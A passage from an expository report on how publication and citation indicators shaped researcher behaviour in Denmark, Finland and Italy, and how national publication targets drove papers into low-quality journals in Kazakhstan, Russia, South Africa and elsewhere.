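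The evidence on journals is better because it concerns what the weights were meant to affect. Australia's universities increased their share of the bottom quartile of journals fastest, and Norway's did not follow this pattern. A more convincing test would use the panels' decisions. When a panel moves a journal from level 1 to level 2, the payment for an article in it triples for Norwegian universities but does not change for Swedish ones. If the weights influence where people publish, the Norwegian share of that journal's papers should rise relative to the Swedish share.

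### Denmark's version

Denmark adopted the model in 2009, before there was much evidence of its effects in Norway. Schneider reports that it had no clear goals for publishing behaviour, and that some of those involved simply expected this indicator to "cause the least damage". Denmark already had a high citation impact and published widely abroad, so the problem Norway had set out to solve was less pressing there.

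Danish policymakers kept the two levels but limited how far a paper's credit could be divided, so that no university received less than a tenth. A university with one of 50 author shares would have received 2 per cent of the points under Norway's original formula and about 14 per cent under the revised one, or 18 per cent with the international bonus. Denmark gave it 10 per cent, which made membership of very large collaborations more valuable than under Norway's original rule.

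They also divided the money into four pools, for science and technology, health, social science and the humanities, and universities competed only within each pool. This prevented the humanities from taking money from medicine merely because their papers had fewer authors. A point was also worth a different amount in each pool, even though researchers earned it under the same rules.

The Technical University of Denmark complained that the system rewarded quantity over impact. Schneider tested this with science and technology publications from 2009. Payment by citations would have suited the university better, but despite its complaint, it was also the largest beneficiary of payment by publications. Schneider thought that universities would find citations harder to influence, but that paying by citations would reinforce the advantages of those already ahead.

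At the outset, 79 per cent of the roughly 8,700 eligible publications in the same data were journal articles, 19 per cent were articles in books, including conference papers, and 2 per cent were books. Most authors had chosen their outlets before they knew the rules, because the government did not agree on the model until June 2009. Under weights like Norway's, an engineer could later have gained by turning a conference paper into a journal article, but one year of data is not enough to show how many did. According to Sivertsen, a Danish evaluation in 2012 found that three years were too few to measure the effects. Schneider also noticed that some ineligible articles had earned points, an error that the open checking of records is supposed to catch.

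Denmark's research output did not rise as policymakers had hoped. Research productivity stayed nearly constant on one measure and fell by 5 per cent on another. But output grew more where universities applied the indicator more fully, which suggests that productivity might otherwise have fallen further. Managers who applied the indicator energetically may also have promoted research in other ways, however, which could also explain the difference. The share of core university funding that depended on the indicator grew from about 1 per cent in 2010 to about 6 per cent in 2018, a few years before Denmark abandoned it.

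### Finland and high-volume journals

Finland attached more money to publications from an early stage. Pölönen (2018) reports in *Applications of, and Experiences with, the Norwegian Model in Finland* that publications had determined 13 per cent of universities' core funding since 2013. The Publication Forum, known as JUFO, rates the outlets, and its panels include nearly 300 researchers. Until recently it had three approved levels, plus a level 0 for outlets that did not meet the criteria.

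The panels have had the most difficulty with what JUFO calls grey area journals, which charge authors a fee for each article and aim to publish as much as possible with as little editorial work as possible. They have editorial boards and send papers to reviewers, so they are not obviously predatory and can meet the formal criteria for level 1. A researcher can then earn the same points as in a more demanding journal, with a better chance of quick acceptance. The Norwegian system has the same weakness. *How to take charge of science policy making research more visible* (Rice, 2013) suggested a 25 per cent bonus for open-access articles in Norway, which could have made such journals more attractive unless the committee excluded them.

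In spring 2024 the Finnish panels decided to move 60 journals to level 0. Aalto University's *Changes to the level ratings of publication channels* (2024) says that MDPI, a large open-access publisher, owned more than a third of them. JUFO had judged each journal independently of its publisher, but in September its steering group allowed panels to consider the publisher's business model, as JUFO's *Grey area journals to level 0* (2024) explains. Journals from MDPI and Frontiers, another open-access publisher, would go to level 0 unless a panel could recommend them without reservation.

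The steering group downgraded another 271 journals in December 2024, effective January 2025. deevybee (2024), in *Finland vs. Germany*, counted 187 from MDPI and 82 from Frontiers. According to JUFO's *Changes to the classification* (2024), the panels kept 16 MDPI journals and 22 Frontiers journals at level 1, about one in eight of the two publishers' journals they had considered. In May 2025 they restored some of the downgraded journals after researchers argued for them.

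MDPI objected in its *Statement on JUFO's Reclassification of MDPI Journals* (2025) that downgrading so many journals at once suggested JUFO had judged the publisher as a whole instead of assessing each journal fairly. The objection is partly justified, since the new policy did presume against the two publishers' journals. JUFO's reason was that a panel cannot easily tell from outside whether a journal's reviewing is reliable, and that a publisher's pursuit of volume could affect all its titles. This presumption reduces the reward for this kind of gaming, but it also penalises researchers who published good work in a well-run journal. Universities are only partly penalised, because level 0 articles still carry some weight in the funding formula.

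Norway has removed several questionable open-access journals from its list, according to the Research on Research Institute (2025), although its indicator stopped applying to universities in 2025.

JUFO made further changes in late 2025. It abolished level 3, which panel members and other users had considered the least credible distinction. Universities and others had also misused level 3 to judge individuals, although JUFO's *User guide for the Publication Forum classification has been updated* (2025) prohibits using the ratings in recruitment or rewards. Level 2 may now include journals that publish up to 25 per cent of the articles on each panel's list. JUFO also required level 1 outlets to have careful and reliable reviewing, and renamed level 0 "other identified publication channels" because it also contained sound new or local journals. The new ratings take effect on 1 January 2027,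 according to JUFO (2026).

Panel members themselves have interests in how journals are rated. JUFO's *Panel meeting (3)* (2025), the minutes of the physics and astronomy panel, shows that five of the panel's 11 members listed recent editorial positions at journals. Members must disclose such ties but can still take part in decisions. The panel also discussed a rule that members declare any journal in which they had published more than once in five years. The panel considered it natural for experts to publish in the journals they rate, and JUFO's staff proposed limiting the rule to journals of exceptional importance to a member's work.

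## Italy's citation thresholds and the rise in self-citation

In 2012, Italy introduced a national qualification for professors. In the sciences, two of its three indicators depended on citations, including researchers' citations to their own papers. Self-citation could therefore help a researcher become a professor, whereas it earns a Norwegian university no points. Italian professors then cited themselves more, and a growing share of the citations to Italian papers came from within Italy. Researchers disagree about how much of this was gaming.

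### The 2010 reform

Italian governments had tried many times to stop favouritism in academic appointments, with modest success. Law 240 of 2010 added a national stage, in which committees of five awarded a qualification called the National Scientific Habilitation. The law also created an evaluation agency, ANVUR, which calculated the indicators for each subject.

The rules divided academic subjects into 184 sectors and counted citations in 109 of them, mostly in science, engineering and medicine. Abramo and colleagues list the indicators for the first round, in 2012, as journal articles since 2002, citations to all of a candidate's work, and a version of the h-index that gives less weight to older papers. ANVUR adjusted the counts for the length of a candidate's career and used the higher of the citation figures from Web of Science and Scopus. In the other 75 sectors, including law and economics,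 ANVUR counted publications, books and articles in leading journals, but not citations.

ANVUR recalculated the thresholds for each new round. At first, they were the medians for existing professors. The two-of-three rule for the sciences varied between sectors, and the first round allowed some exceptions. Candidates who passed the thresholds still needed the committee's approval to get the habilitation, which only allowed them to compete for a job. Even so, the first round attracted 59,148 applications, more than half of them from people already on the staff of Italian universities.

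The indicators also mattered to people who were not applying for the habilitation. University hiring committees had to consider the indicators when ranking candidates who already had it. Full professors had no further promotion to seek, but in the sciences only those who passed all three thresholds could enter the draw for seats on the national committees.

ANVUR also ran a national assessment of universities' research, the VQR. The first round began in 2011 and covered work from 2004 to 2010, and the second began in 2015 and covered 2011 to 2014. Algorithms that used citation indicators graded many of the articles, while reviewers assessed books. Both the VQR and the habilitation counted self-citations, and the two began within about a year of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

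### A candidate just below the thresholds

Suppose the medians for associate professors in some field are 20 articles, 150 citations and an h-index of 6, ignoring the adjustments for age. A candidate with 16 articles, 146 citations and an h-index of 6 exceeds none of them. The candidate's sixth and seventh most cited papers have six and five citations.

One more citation to the sixth paper and two more to the seventh would raise the h-index to 7. Two further citations to any of the candidate's papers would bring the total to 151. The candidate can supply all five citations by publishing two new papers, one with three self-citations and the other with two.

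| Indicator | Must exceed | Before | After two papers with five self-citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Citations | 150 | 146 | 151 |
| h-index | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The candidate now passes two of the three thresholds. Passing the article threshold would have taken five new papers, and the candidate would still have needed to pass a second one.

Reviewers would have little reason to object to a candidate citing five of their own papers in a new one. Professors in the sciences already averaged 1.74 self-citations per publication between 2008 and 2012, and physicists averaged 3.18. The five papers might also be relevant to the new work, in which case the candidate has done nothing wrong.

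If every professor in the field also added five citations, the gain would not last. The median would rise to 155, and the candidate would again fall short, as would a colleague with the same record who had added none. Abramo and colleagues therefore argue that self-citation gaming is more serious when a few people do it, because they gain at others' expense, whereas widespread gaming mostly raises the thresholds.

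### Changes in individual professors' self-citation

Scarpa, Bianco and Tagliafico (2018) followed 7,151 engineering professors from 2006 to 2016 and calculated the share of citations they received each year that were self-citations. According to Abramo and colleagues' summary, the average share rose conspicuously after the evaluations began. Baccini and colleagues add that it peaked in 2013, at the time of the second habilitation round. The study covered one discipline and did not adjust for other causes, such as longer publication lists, which give researchers more of their own work to cite.

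Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019) followed a smaller group, 866 professors in genetics, psychiatry, engineering management and applied economics, from 2002 to 2014. Applied economics served as the comparison group because its habilitation did not count citations. Self-citation increased strongly among the scientists who had most to gain from it, namely assistant professors, associate professors and those with relatively few citations. A general change in citing habits would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Abramo and colleagues considered the method rigorous but thought three scientific fields were too few for a conclusion about Italian science. The study also covered only two years after the first round.

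In their own, much larger study, Abramo and colleagues examined 15,037 professors in the sciences who held posts throughout 2001 to 2017, and counted only citations by professors to their own papers. They compared 2008–2012 with 2013–2017 because the criteria appeared in June 2012, and a researcher could hardly have written and published a paper in response before the end of that year. Self-citations per publication rose from 1.74 to 2.00. The largest increase was in civil engineering, where they rose by half, from 1.07 to 1.61.

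To adjust for other causes, they estimated a model of this form:

log(self-citations per paper) = effect of the period after 2012 + effects of the controls + effect of the individual professor

The controls included the number of recent papers the professor could cite, the number of co-authors, whether any were foreign, the range of subjects the professor published in, academic field and rank, and a gradual time trend. With these controls, self-citation was 9.5 per cent higher after 2012. The earlier average was 1.74 per paper, so this is about one more self-citation in every six papers. The rate increased in every scientific area and at every rank. When the researchers estimated each year separately, they found a notable jump in 2013.

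| Group | Share of the sample | Change after 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and associate professors without the 2012 habilitation | 43.9% | +15.0% |
| Full professors | 37.7% | +9.9% |
| Assistant professors who obtained it | 6.2% | +4.2% |
| Associate professors who obtained it | 12.2% | +3.3% |

Self-citation rose most among people who still needed the habilitation and least among associate professors who had already qualified for the top rank. The groups in between fit the incentives less well. Assistant professors who had qualified for the next rank still needed a second habilitation to become full professors, yet their self-citation rose by less than half as much as that of full professors, whose only direct incentive was the chance to sit on a committee.

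Some of the difference between groups may also come from how the habilitation selected people. Before 2013, assistant professors who went on to qualify already cited themselves more than those without the habilitation, which would have helped them pass. People selected partly for unusually high or low figures tend to move towards the average afterwards. Before 2013, after adjustment, the group without the habilitation cited themselves about 22 per cent less than the successful assistant professors, and afterwards about 14 per cent less. Movement towards the average could explain part of this narrowing, but not the rise in self-citation in all four groups.

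Individual professors varied widely around these averages. Of the 14,259 whose rates Abramo and colleagues could compare directly, 41 per cent did not increase their self-citation. Individual rates fluctuate, so some of the other 59 per cent would have risen without any policy. The researchers used the largest falls to decide which rises were extreme. With one exception, no professor's change was more than 6.25 self-citations per paper below the average change, and only 22 professors, or 0.15 per cent, were more than 6.25 above it.

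This is good evidence that few established professors put large numbers of self-citations in their papers, but weak evidence about modest gaming, since the candidate in the example needed only two or three self-citations in each of two papers. The sample also excludes doctoral graduates and temporary researchers without a professorial post, whose chance of an academic career could depend on the habilitation.

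### Inwardness

None of these studies could detect citation clubs. Baccini and colleagues looked for the combined effect of self-citation and clubs on a whole country by measuring its inwardness, the percentage of its citations that are country self-citations. They counted a citation as a country self-citation if the citing and cited papers shared at least one author country. The figures for China given earlier used fractional counting, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable. The data came from Scopus and covered papers published from 2000 to 2016 in the G10, which has 11 member countries.

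Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62 per cent for papers published in 2000 to 30.73 per cent for those published in 2016. Italy moved from sixth place to second, behind the United States. Until 2009 its inwardness grew at about the same rate as that of Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The table shows the change in percentage points for some of the countries.

| Country | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
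|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| Netherlands | 2.00 | 3.54 |
| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
| Mean of all 11 | 1.24 | 3.98 |

The mean for 2008–2016 includes Italy. In the other ten countries, inwardness rose by an average of 3.55 points. If Italy's had risen by the same amount, it would have reached about 26 per cent instead of 30.7. Italian papers gained about seven extra country self-citations for every 100 citations they would have received in that case. Some of the rise in every country may be because recent papers had less time to collect citations.

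Italy also had the largest increase in 23 of the 27 fields. The exceptions were physics and astronomy, earth and planetary sciences, nursing, and multidisciplinary research.

### Other explanations for the increase

Baccini and colleagues reasoned by elimination. A country self-citation is either a normal by-product of research or a strategic attempt to raise someone's indicators. They considered whether greater international collaboration or narrower specialisation could have increased the normal kind, rejected both explanations, and concluded that Italian scientists had adopted strategic citing on a large scale. This argument works only if nothing else could have increased normal country self-citations.

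International collaboration can raise inwardness. If a French team cites a paper by Italian and French authors, the citation counts as a country self-citation for both countries. But the share of Italian papers with foreign co-authors did not rise unusually, and by 2016 it was the lowest among the European countries in the comparison.

That share does not show which countries Italians were working with. Abramo and colleagues point out that every American citation to an Italian–American paper counts as Italian, even if the citing authors had nothing to do with the paper. If Italians had replaced Belgian partners with American ones, inwardness would have risen while the share of international papers stayed the same. Such changes are unlikely to explain most of the rise, because physics, where very large multinational teams are common, was one of the few fields in which Italy did not have the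 largest increase.

Specialisation could have a similar effect, since researchers who concentrate on a narrow topic have fewer other people to cite. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence against this, but thought it implausible that researchers in so many fields had narrowed their interests at the same time, and only in Italy. Abramo and colleagues provide better evidence in their study of individual professors. They adjusted for the number of subject categories in which each professor published and still found the 9.5 per cent increase, although a professor could have specialised within a single category.

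It is much harder to rule out that professors began crediting their own relevant work more carefully. Those who still need the habilitation have the most reason to do this, so the result would look much the same as gaming. The findings of Seeber and colleagues and of Abramo and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence that professors responded to the rules than that they responded dishonestly. Abramo and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish careful crediting from gaming, and suggest case studies. These could examine whether the added citations went to papers relevant to the new work, or mainly to papers just short of the citations needed to raise the author's h-index.

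Better research should attract more citations from abroad as well as from Italy, so it does not explain why the domestic share increased. Growth in output might explain it, because more Italian papers would be available to cite Italian work. If Italy's share of the world's papers had grown by a tenth, and Italians' preference for domestic work had stayed the same, inwardness would have risen by roughly a tenth, or just over two points from its 2008 level. The habilitation may have encouraged some of the growth in output, since it also counted articles.

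Differences between fields are a stronger reason not to blame the habilitation alone. It did not count citations in economics, the social sciences or the humanities, yet these were among the 23 fields in which Italy's inwardness rose most. Baccini and colleagues advise caution about the results for the humanities and social sciences, though not economics, because Scopus covers Italian work in those fields poorly. The VQR may have encouraged citation in all these fields, and some scientists may publish in journals that Scopus classifies under economics. But Italian citation habits may also have changed for reasons unrelated to promotion.

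Inwardness began to rise faster for papers published around 2010, before the habilitation began. But the measure assigns each citation to the year of the cited paper, so a 2013 citation to a 2009 paper raised the figure for 2009. In the preprint of their study, Baccini and colleagues add that the habilitation counted citations over 10 or 15 years, so a citation to a recent paper would remain useful for longer. The version of the h-index used in the first round also favoured recent papers. These factors explain the early start, but they also make it hard to date the change in behaviour precisely from the country figures.

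The increase in individual self-citation also looks too small to explain the whole increase in inwardness. In the Norwegian data mentioned earlier, about 21 of every 100 citations were self-citations on the broad definition. If the Italian rate was similar before 2013, a 9.5 per cent rise would have added about two citations per 100, compared with the seven or so that Italy gained beyond the trend elsewhere. This estimate is rough because Norway's rate may not apply to Italy and Abramo and colleagues used the narrow definition. The remaining five or so citations per 100 might have come from citation clubs, from researchers outside the professors' sample or from legitimate causes. Neither study identified any clubs, so the claim that they were widespread depends on ruling out other explanations.

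### The rebuttal and the question of excluding self-citations

D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019) responded to the country study within weeks in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, partly because the metascientist John Ioannidis had told *Nature* that the effect was not extreme and might be due to chance or to a minority of researchers. Using Ioannidis and colleagues' database of the world's most cited scientists in 2017, which included 2,303 Italians, they calculated each person's ratio of self-citations to citations from others. The distribution for Italy resembled those for France, Germany and Japan, while ratios in the United Kingdom and the United States were lower.

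D'Antuono and Ciavarella also found that 48 people in Italy, or 2.08 per cent, had at least as many self-citations as citations from others. The share in the other five countries ranged from 0.21 per cent in the United States to 0.56 per cent in Japan. When self-citations were excluded, Italians whose national ranking worsened fell by an average of 19.5 per cent, compared with 10 to 12 per cent in Japan, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. They acknowledged these signs of a "Baccini effect" but considered the numbers too small to be worrying.

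The rebuttal shows that most of Italy's leading scientists did not depend on self-citation for their position. It does not refute the country study, because these scientists had the least need to game the thresholds. Seeber and colleagues found the strongest response among less cited researchers, and D'Antuono and Ciavarella themselves suspected that the problem lay mainly with this group. Chance is also a poor explanation for Abramo and colleagues' later finding that self-citation rose in every scientific area.

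D'Antuono and Ciavarella also argued that the evaluations had improved Italian research. Italy had 2,065 scientists in a list of the most cited over 22 years and 11.5 per cent more in a list for 2017 alone, whereas the other five countries all had fewer in the 2017 list. This suggests that Italian scientists had recently done well, but it doesn't show why. The 22-year list includes several years after the reform, so the two lists don't separate the periods before and after it.

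D'Antuono and Ciavarella defended ANVUR but recommended that it exclude self-citations, at least for young and junior researchers. In the example above, the candidate would then gain nothing from the five citations. Abramo and colleagues opposed the idea because it would penalise honest researchers, especially those who publish a lot on a narrow subject. They estimated that for every additional self-citation that might be illegitimate, the exclusion would discard about ten previously regarded as legitimate. They preferred to rely on editors and reviewers, who can judge whether a particular citation belongs in a paper, although reviewers would probably miss small increases in self-citation.

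Baccini and colleagues raised a different objection in a Times Higher Education article that the Italian research policy site ROARS republished in October 2019. They argued that excluding self-citations would strengthen the incentive to form citation clubs. The candidate and a colleague could each add five citations to the other's papers without citing themselves. This requires a willing partner, though, so excluding self-citations would still make gaming harder.

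### What happened to Italy's citation ranking

Italy overtook the United States in citation impact in 2012 to rank second in the G8, behind the United Kingdom. Baccini and colleagues called the recent rise "in essence, a mirage" created by changes in how Italians cited. They thought it implausible that evaluation had transformed Italian research while the government was cutting research funding and recruitment. The cuts are a reason to look closely at the figures but not evidence of gaming.

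Baccini and colleagues did not calculate how much of the improvement came from additional domestic citations, but it can be estimated from their inwardness figures. If all of Italy's increase in inwardness beyond the trend elsewhere was artificial, and citations from other countries were unaffected, the extra domestic citations raised citations per paper by about 7 per cent for work published in 2016. Without a boost of that size, a country with a citation impact of 1.5 times the world average would fall to about 1.4. That could change the order of two countries with similar scores, but it would not erase a large improvement. The estimate is too low if self-citations attracted further citations from abroad, and too high if some of the additional domestic citations were deserved.

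Strategic citing is even less likely to explain why Italy overtook the United States. The habilitation criteria appeared only in mid-2012, and one of the sources D'Antuono and Ciavarella cite for Italy's improved position is a *Nature* news item from December 2013. If the ranking was already public by then, few papers written in response to the criteria could have contributed to it. Gaming could have inflated Italy's position more in later years.

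Removing all country self-citations would not put the United States back ahead of Italy either. The United States has the highest inwardness in the G10, so its citation impact would fall by a larger proportion than Italy's. This comparison disadvantages the United States, because it produces so much research that fewer researchers are left abroad to cite it.

The habilitation may also have brought benefits. Abramo and D'Angelo (2020) found that far fewer unproductive scholars advanced to professorships after it began. This was close to the reform's original purpose, though some of those who did advance may still have gamed their self-citations.

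### The end of the habilitation

Italy abolished the habilitation through Law 129 of 16 July 2026, which Parliament had given final approval on 7 July. According to Il Post's *È stata approvata la riforma dei concorsi universitari proposta dal governo* (2026), the government wanted to reduce nepotism and the surplus of people who had qualified for professorships but had no post. It also thought the habilitation gave candidates a false expectation of a job. The critics included 144 scientific societies. Opponents said the change would give individual universities more power and make it easier to design a competition for a favoured candidate, which is close to the problem the 2010 reform was meant to solve.

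Candidates will now certify that they meet minimum requirements, which the ministry will set by decree after a proposal from ANVUR. Ciavarella and Cacucciolo (2026) explain in *Reclutamento universitario* that universities will then choose through local competitions. Each committee will have one internal member, plus four external members for a full professorship or two for an associate professorship. Most members will be chosen by lot. Committees will assess between 10 and 15 publications per candidate, and ANVUR will evaluate the people appointed three years after their appointment.

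The ministry and Italy's anti-corruption authority agreed on 30 July to work together on the principles for the decrees, as il Giornale's *Università, MUR-ANAC firmano protocollo per trasparenza nei concorsi e reclutamento* (2026) reported. The ministry had planned to issue the decrees in October and November, but they were running late in early November.

The effect on self-citation will depend on what the decrees require. If they set a minimum number of citations and count self-citations, candidates just below it will still have a reason to cite themselves. A fixed minimum would at least prevent one group's self-citations from raising the threshold for the next, as could happen when ANVUR used medians. Self-certification also makes false declarations possible, though a university could check most claims against the databases. Once candidates have met the minimum, committees that read their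 publications carefully would have less reason to reward additional citations.

Ciavarella and Cacucciolo think the reform goes in the right direction but remains mainly bibliometric and bureaucratic. Ciavarella, apparently the same researcher who co-wrote the 2019 rebuttal, now joins Cacucciolo in arguing that numerical thresholds distort behaviour and that independent experts should read a small number of works. They also want at least a guaranteed share of a university's performance funding to depend on the quality of its appointments, so that it would lose money if it chose badly.

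## National publication targets and low-quality journals

Italy's thresholds depended on how often other researchers cited a candidate. Several other governments used a simpler test to award degrees, judge universities or distribute money. They checked whether a paper had appeared in an indexed journal or one on an approved list. This test treats all approved journals alike, so an author who needs a publication can choose whichever journal is easiest to get into, and some journals make their money from these authors.

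### How a requirement creates a market

Suppose a country with 1,000 doctoral candidates a year starts requiring each of them to publish a paper in an indexed journal, and selective journals accept papers from 400 of them. The other 600 must improve their work, wait, or find an easier indexed journal. A journal that accepts all 600 papers at $500 each earns $300,000, and careful reviewing would only reduce its income.

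The database may eventually remove the journal, but a candidate only needs it to stay indexed until the university awards the degree. *The extent of South African authored articles in predatory journals* (Mouton and Valentine, 2017) describes how slow removal can be. The *African Journal of Business Management* grew from 243 pages in 2007 to 13,579 in 2011. Some authors reportedly invented two reviewers, created email addresses for them and wrote their own favourable reviews. Thomson Reuters, which then owned Web of Science, removed the journal in February 2012, about 18 months after receiving serious questions about its practices. South African authors published 53 papers there in 2010, 120 in 2011 and a peak of 214 in 2012.

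Most estimates of the size of this market rely on lists that Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, maintained until January 2017. Beall named journals and whole publishers as "potential, possible, or probable" predators. Savina and Sterligov (2020), in *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level*, matched the August 2016 lists with Scopus titles and added journals that Scopus had dropped over concerns about their publishing practices. They left out the publisher Frontiers, whose place on Beall's list was controversial. This gave them 637 suspected journals.

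### Papers for degrees in Kazakhstan and Indonesia

Kazakhstan's education ministry issued new rules in March 2011 that required doctoral candidates to have at least seven publications on their thesis topic. Three had to be in journals that the authorities recommended, three in conference proceedings, and one in an international journal that was in Scopus or had an impact factor in Web of Science. The table gives Savina and Sterligov's figures for the percentage of each country's Scopus papers that appeared in suspected journals.

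| Country | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2.2 | 6.4 | 17.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 18.7 |
| Indonesia | 11.1 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 28.3 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 30.4 |
| Russia | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Iran | 12.7 | 21.0 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 3.8 |

Within two years of the new rules, almost half of Kazakhstan's papers were in suspected journals. More than a quarter of its 2014 papers appeared in one of them, *Life Science Journal*, and another 5.5 per cent in *World Applied Sciences Journal*. Elsevier removed both from Scopus that year. Although the two had published over 30 per cent of the country's papers, the share of papers in suspected journals fell by only 11 percentage points in 2015 and then rose again, presumably because many authors had moved to other suspected journals.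 In 2016 a journal of environmental and science education published nearly 9 per cent of Kazakh papers, and Elsevier removed it too.

The size and timing of the increase make this the most convincing of the national cases, although Savina and Sterligov do not claim to have proved that the degree rules caused it. The rules may also have encouraged ordinary publishing. Kazakhstan's Scopus papers rose from 272 in 2008 to 2,589 in 2017. About 2,100 of the 2017 papers, nearly eight times the 2008 total, were in journals outside the suspected group, but some of those journals may have been equally weak and missing from Beall's list.

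The ministry responded by adding more numerical requirements and recommending more lists of approved journals. The new requirements included a threshold based on CiteScore, a citation measure for journals in Scopus, but some suspected journals still met it.

Indonesia's publication rules are harder to link to its share of papers in suspected low-quality journals. A 2015 regulation required graduate students to publish in an accredited journal and doctoral candidates in an international one. Another regulation required academics to publish in an international or accredited journal at least once every three years. But the share of papers in suspected journals had more than doubled between 2012 and 2014, before the student requirement, and rose only slightly afterwards. Earlier pressures may already have been driving authors to these journals, or the growth may have had other causes.

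### Russia's targets for universities

A presidential decree of May 2012 called for Russia's share of papers in Web of Science to reach 2.44 per cent by 2015. The government also wanted at least five Russian universities in the top 100 of world rankings by 2020. Through Project 5-100, it supported 21 universities and expected each to publish more indexed papers every year.

The share of Russian papers published in suspect journals rose from under 1 per cent in 2012 to 8.4 per cent in 2016. According to Savina and Sterligov, the surge began at some of the universities in the programme and soon spread. They give no figures for individual universities, which would have been a much better test than the national trend. The programme was only one of several pressures, since Russian universities were also paying bonuses for papers, and degree and tenure rules had begun to refer to publication counts.

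Suspected journals account for little of the growth in Russia's Scopus papers, which doubled from 30,801 in 2008 to 62,406 in 2017. Only about 2,000 of the 2017 papers were in suspected journals. The rest of the increase could have come from more research, more international collaboration, a move away from domestic journals or wider Scopus coverage.

### Payment per paper in South Africa and the Czech Republic

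The South African government pays universities a subsidy for each paper in a journal on one of the lists it recognises, under a policy adopted in 2003. The subsidy averaged around R100,000 for a paper credited in full to one university, or roughly $7,500 at 2017 exchange rates. The Nigerian publisher of the *African Journal of Business Management* charged authors $550 to $650 for articles in two of its other journals, so a university could pay the fee and receive more than ten times as much in subsidy.

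Mouton and Valentine examined 116,373 papers that universities had submitted for subsidy between 2005 and 2014. Beall's lists covered 57 of the journals, which had published 4,245 of the papers. They then checked each of these journals for signs of deception, such as invented impact factors or implausible editorial boards, one of which included a professor who had died in 2003. They set aside ten journals, some because Beall appeared to be wrong and others for lack of evidence. The remaining 47 had published 3,906 papers, or 3.4 per cent of the total. The evidence of deception was strong for journals with 2,891 of these papers and weak for those with the other 1,015.

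They estimated that the government had paid between R100 million and R300 million for such papers. At R100,000 each, the papers in journals with strong evidence against them would have cost R289 million, and both groups together R391 million. The true figure is lower if universities shared credit for many of the papers with institutions that did not receive the subsidy.

All universities could earn the subsidy, but their use of these journals varied widely. The share of papers published in them was 0.3 per cent at the University of Cape Town and about 25 per cent at Fort Hare, Walter Sisulu and Mangosuthu, though Mangosuthu had only 135 papers in total. Established research universities may have had more staff able to publish in selective journals, and more to lose from a poor reputation. Social science and management were also more affected than the natural sciences, perhaps because one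 of the government's recognised lists, the International Bibliography of the Social Sciences, did not use citation data to select journals.

The increase was fastest after 2010, although the subsidy had been available throughout the period. One likely reason is that there were more places to publish. *Predatory journals in Scopus* (2017), a study by the Prague think tank IDEA at CERGE-EI, found that journals on Beall's lists had fewer than 2,000 documents in Scopus in 2004 and nearly 60,000 in 2015, almost 3 per cent of the database. South African authors kept using other journals after one was removed. As their papers in the *African Journal of Business Management* fell from 214 in 2012 to none in 2014, their papers in the six other most popular journals with strong evidence against them rose from 335 to 572. However, Mouton and Valentine treated rapid growth as a sign that a journal was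 predatory, so rising numbers in those journals are less surprising.

Universities broke no funding rule by claiming the subsidy, because all 47 journals were on a recognised list at the time. Many authors may also have mistaken the journals for legitimate ones rather than gamed the system. *Do not feed the predators* (De Jager et al., 2017) examined South African papers in such journals and found that most authors had published in them only once, whereas an author seeking easy subsidised papers would have had reason to return. In March 2017, South Africa's National Research Foundation announced that it might refuse to consider grant applications that showed evidence of predatory publishing.

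The Czech Republic had a similar incentive but a much smaller problem. From the late 2000s, its government allocated institutional funding using points awarded for each research output. A paper's points depended heavily on whether Scopus indexed the journal, and IDEA at CERGE-EI pointed out that this gave papers in indexed predatory journals a financial advantage. Yet Czech authors published only a few hundred papers a year in such journals, mostly in a handful of titles that officials could easily have tracked. Savina and Sterligov estimated that 1.6 per cent of Czech papers from 2011 to 2018 appeared in suspected predatory journals, compared with 0.7 per cent in Poland and 2.8 per cent in Slovakia. In 2017, the government began replacing the points system with an evaluation that relied more on expert review.

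Countries with other kinds of publication funding also had low shares. In Australia, 0.6 per cent of papers were in suspected journals, and in Norway 0.5 per cent were. Paying for publications therefore does not by itself lead large numbers of authors to publish in these journals. In China, where universities paid authors directly, the share was 3.3 per cent, though this amounted to about 94,000 papers.

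### Which countries were most affected

The most thorough comparison of countries is by Vít Macháček and Martin Srholec, the economists who wrote the Czech study. They published it twice, because the first journal retracted it. For *Predatory publishing in Scopus* (Macháček and Srholec, 2021), they downloaded Beall's lists on 1 April 2016 and searched for every listed journal and publisher in Ulrichsweb, a directory of periodicals. They then compared the serial numbers in the directory with those on the journals' own websites, to avoid confusing journals with similar names. They found 3,293 journals, of which 324 had articles in Scopus from 2015 to 2017. Those 324 journals had published about 164,000 articles, or 2.8 per cent of the articles in the database.

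Macháček and Srholec's republished *Predatory publishing in Scopus* (2022) reports the same numbers of journals and articles. It covers 172 countries and finds that Kazakhstan and Indonesia had the highest shares of articles in suspected predatory journals, at about 17 per cent, followed by Iraq, Albania and Malaysia. Some countries had none. South Korea had the highest share among advanced countries, according to passages from the republished study quoted in iSchools' *News Feature* (2022).

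These percentages depend heavily on which journals researchers include. Savina and Sterligov included nearly twice as many suspected journals, among them those that Scopus had already dropped, and found shares for Kazakhstan of 36, 42 and 19 per cent over the same three years. Both studies put Kazakhstan and Indonesia at the top, so the ranking of the worst-affected countries is more reliable than the exact shares.

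To find out what high shares had in common, Macháček and Srholec estimated a model of this general form, using separate figures for four fields of research in each country:

share in suspected journals = effects of income and income² + effects of research output and output² + other features of the country + effect of the field

The squared terms allow the share to rise with income and then fall, and the researchers found this pattern. In the first version, the share peaked at about the income of India, Nigeria and Pakistan. It also rose with the size of a country's research sector, then levelled off among fairly large ones. A plausible explanation is that middle-income governments could afford to reward publication before they had enough experts to judge what researchers published, while small systems were easier to supervise. But the researchers had no data on each country's evaluation rules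 and acknowledged that they could "only speculate" that these made the main difference. Their study shows where the problem was greatest, but the evidence that targets caused it comes mainly from national cases such as Kazakhstan.

### The retraction and republication

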